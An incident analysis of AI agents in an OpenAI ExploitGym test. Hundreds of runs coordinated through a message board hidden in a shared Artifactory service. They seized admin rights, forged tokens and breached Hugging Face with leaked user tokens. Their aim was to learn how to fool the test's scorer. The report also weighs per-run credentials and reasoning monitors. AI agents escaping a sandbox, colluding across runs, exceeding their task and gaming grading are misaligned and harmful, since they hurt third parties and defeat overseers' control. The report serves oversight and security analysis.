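OpenAI also set the scope of the investigation. The researchers covered 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all their transcripts came from the last week of that period. They did not examine the events in May, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems or the quality of OpenAI's response. Redwood Research states in its copy of the report that the researchers took no payment from OpenAI for the assessment.

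Despite the gaps, the transcripts and Hugging Face's reconstruction agree on the course of the attack. Messages on the board and actions in Hugging Face's count both peaked on 11 July. Activity fell on 12 July, and the transcripts show that a large share of the runs ended together around the start of that day, though the researchers don't know why. One count comes mainly from logs on the outside machine and the other from OpenAI's systems, so the two are largely independent.

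### Why the agents attacked

The accounts differ on the agents' motive. Hugging Face believes the agents wanted to steal the solutions to the test, and OpenAI's report also describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal answers. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

To pass an ExploitGym task, an agent has to submit a "flag", a secret piece of data that proves it broke into the target program. Many of the tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way. Within hours of starting the message board, agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. OpenAI's version of the test did not check transcripts for how a flag was obtained, but the agents believed that the scorer would read them and fail any agent that had not broken in. They hoped that records of other ExploitGym runs on Hugging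 Face would show how this supposed check worked, so that they could fool it.

The two motives would look almost the same to Hugging Face, since either could lead an agent to download private files about the test. Only the transcripts could show the difference, and they support the explanation about the scorer, because an agent that can already calculate its flag has little need to steal it. Still, the 700 agents may not all have had the same motive, and the researchers relied heavily on AI tools to read the transcripts.

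The transcripts also show agents recognising that the attack was outside their task and joining anyway, partly to help the other agents. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon took part.

The table shows which records settled the main questions, and why the others could not.

| Question | Records that settled it | Why other records were not enough |
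|---|---|---|
| What did the agents reach at Hugging Face? | Hugging Face's platform logs, with the logs from the outside machine | A transcript contains only what came back to one agent |
| Which models took part? | OpenAI's transcripts: about 95% of the agents ran an internal research model and about 5% GPT-5.6 Sol | Hugging Face had the commands but not the exchanges with the model |
| Why did they attack? | The agents' written reasoning and messages | Downloads of test files fit more than one motive |
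| How did separate runs work together? | The message board, matched to transcripts | Hugging Face could not see the board, and each transcript covered one run |
| Were the two companies investigating the same attack? | The credentials, hostname and storage account that appeared in both inquiries | Each company had only its own side |

### What a credential per run would have changed

If every run had used its own Artifactory credential in May, the service could have logged which run wrote each note and which runs read it. OpenAI could then have set an alert for files that passed from one run to another. The alert would have had to ignore ordinary packages, because Artifactory is designed to save a package that one agent requests and give the same copy to the next agent that requests it.

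Separate credentials would also have let the responders on 27 June cut off only the runs that were using the message board while the rest of the test continued. They might not have done this, since they decided that the test didn't need to stop at all, but a smaller interruption is easier to justify when the evidence is still uncertain.

On 26 June, the agents started from the shared credential and exploited a flaw in Artifactory to gain administrator rights. The exploit would also have worked if each run had had its own credential, but the log would probably have shown which run started it. Later records would have been less reliable because the agents created their own administrator accounts, 22 of which responders later removed, and on 13 July stole a signing key and forged a token.

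The rebuild of 6 July shows why removing a shared credential is not enough. Agents had a new message board less than three days later. They could apparently use parts of the rebuilt service without identifying themselves, since OpenAI's event table includes successful anonymous requests, which reveal even less about the caller than requests made with a shared credential.

Separate Artifactory credentials would have made little difference at Hugging Face, where the agents signed in with ordinary users' tokens that they had found in public and shared on the message board. Hugging Face's identity log would therefore have shown those users, and any of hundreds of runs could have used the same token. OpenAI's identifier for a run would not have reached Hugging Face unless the agents had chosen to send it.

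The largest benefit would have come afterwards, when Wijk and colleagues had to search the transcripts to find out who had written a message. With a credential for each run and a log the agents couldn't edit, they could have looked up most of the answers.

### Would OpenAI's current monitoring have caught it?

OpenAI claims that the monitoring it had in place by 26 August, which reads models' written reasoning, would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI doesn't specify which activity would have triggered the alert. The table shows how much warning the most likely activities would have given, depending on whether the breach began when Hugging Face's server first returned confidential settings or when agents first ran a command there.

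| Possible trigger | Hours before the first settings leaked | Hours before the first command |
|---|---|---|
| First public website reached, 8 July | 77 | 88 |
| New message board, 8 July | 61 | 72 |
| First commands on the outside machine, 9 July | 44 | 56 |
| Hugging Face credentials shared, 10 July | 19 | 30 |

The timing is therefore plausible. Even a monitor that missed the first two events could have given almost two days' warning. The agents also wrote openly about what they were doing, which would have made monitoring easier.

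It is less certain that the page would have prevented the attack. On 27 June, two weeks before the breach, OpenAI's staff received an alert and correctly identified the message board, but the run continued. OpenAI has since adopted a stricter rule for its most serious alerts. The people it pages are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The port sweep was real, so this rule would have required a pause on 27 June if OpenAI had classed the alert as serious enough.

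False alarms are another difficulty. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests and asked them to break into software, so innocent runs were also full of reasoning about hacking. A useful monitor has to distinguish an attack on the assigned target from an attack on anything else. OpenAI hasn't published how many false alarms its monitor would have raised in the same week, and Wijk and colleagues didn't test the claim. The real escape caught in September is better evidence that the monitoring works.

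A simpler check, an alert for any destination outside a short list of package sites, might also have caught the first event without anyone having to interpret the agents' reasoning. The first public website the agents reached through the rebuilt Artifactory was an open-source project's bug tracker, which is not a source of packages.

### OpenAI's monitoring commitments

Before the incident, OpenAI monitored written reasoning mainly where staff used its models for coding, rather than in research runs like these. The alerts in June and July came from a network scan, an outage and unusual identity activity, and none came from the model traces.

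In its report of 26 August, OpenAI said it had extended this monitoring to the training and testing of its most advanced models, with the goal of covering every workload in which a model can use tools. The monitors examine reasoning, tool actions and sequences of activity for signs of deception, data theft or attempts to get around security controls. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the monitors flagging a concern, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. It was also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers.

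Other changes should give investigators more to compare with the traces. OpenAI is setting a minimum standard for logging identity, network and administrative activity across its research systems, and adding sensors to the machines that run the agents. It is also planting traps for intruders and testing its alerts automatically. It plans to give responders a tool that can find and stop every run of a particular test, model or type of agent.

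OpenAI is also writing rules on when staff must report suspicious behaviour to other teams and who may decide to stop a run. Unauthorised coordination between runs is one of the triggers. To apply that trigger to a service many agents share, staff need to know which run made each request, but the published plan doesn't include a separate credential for each run.
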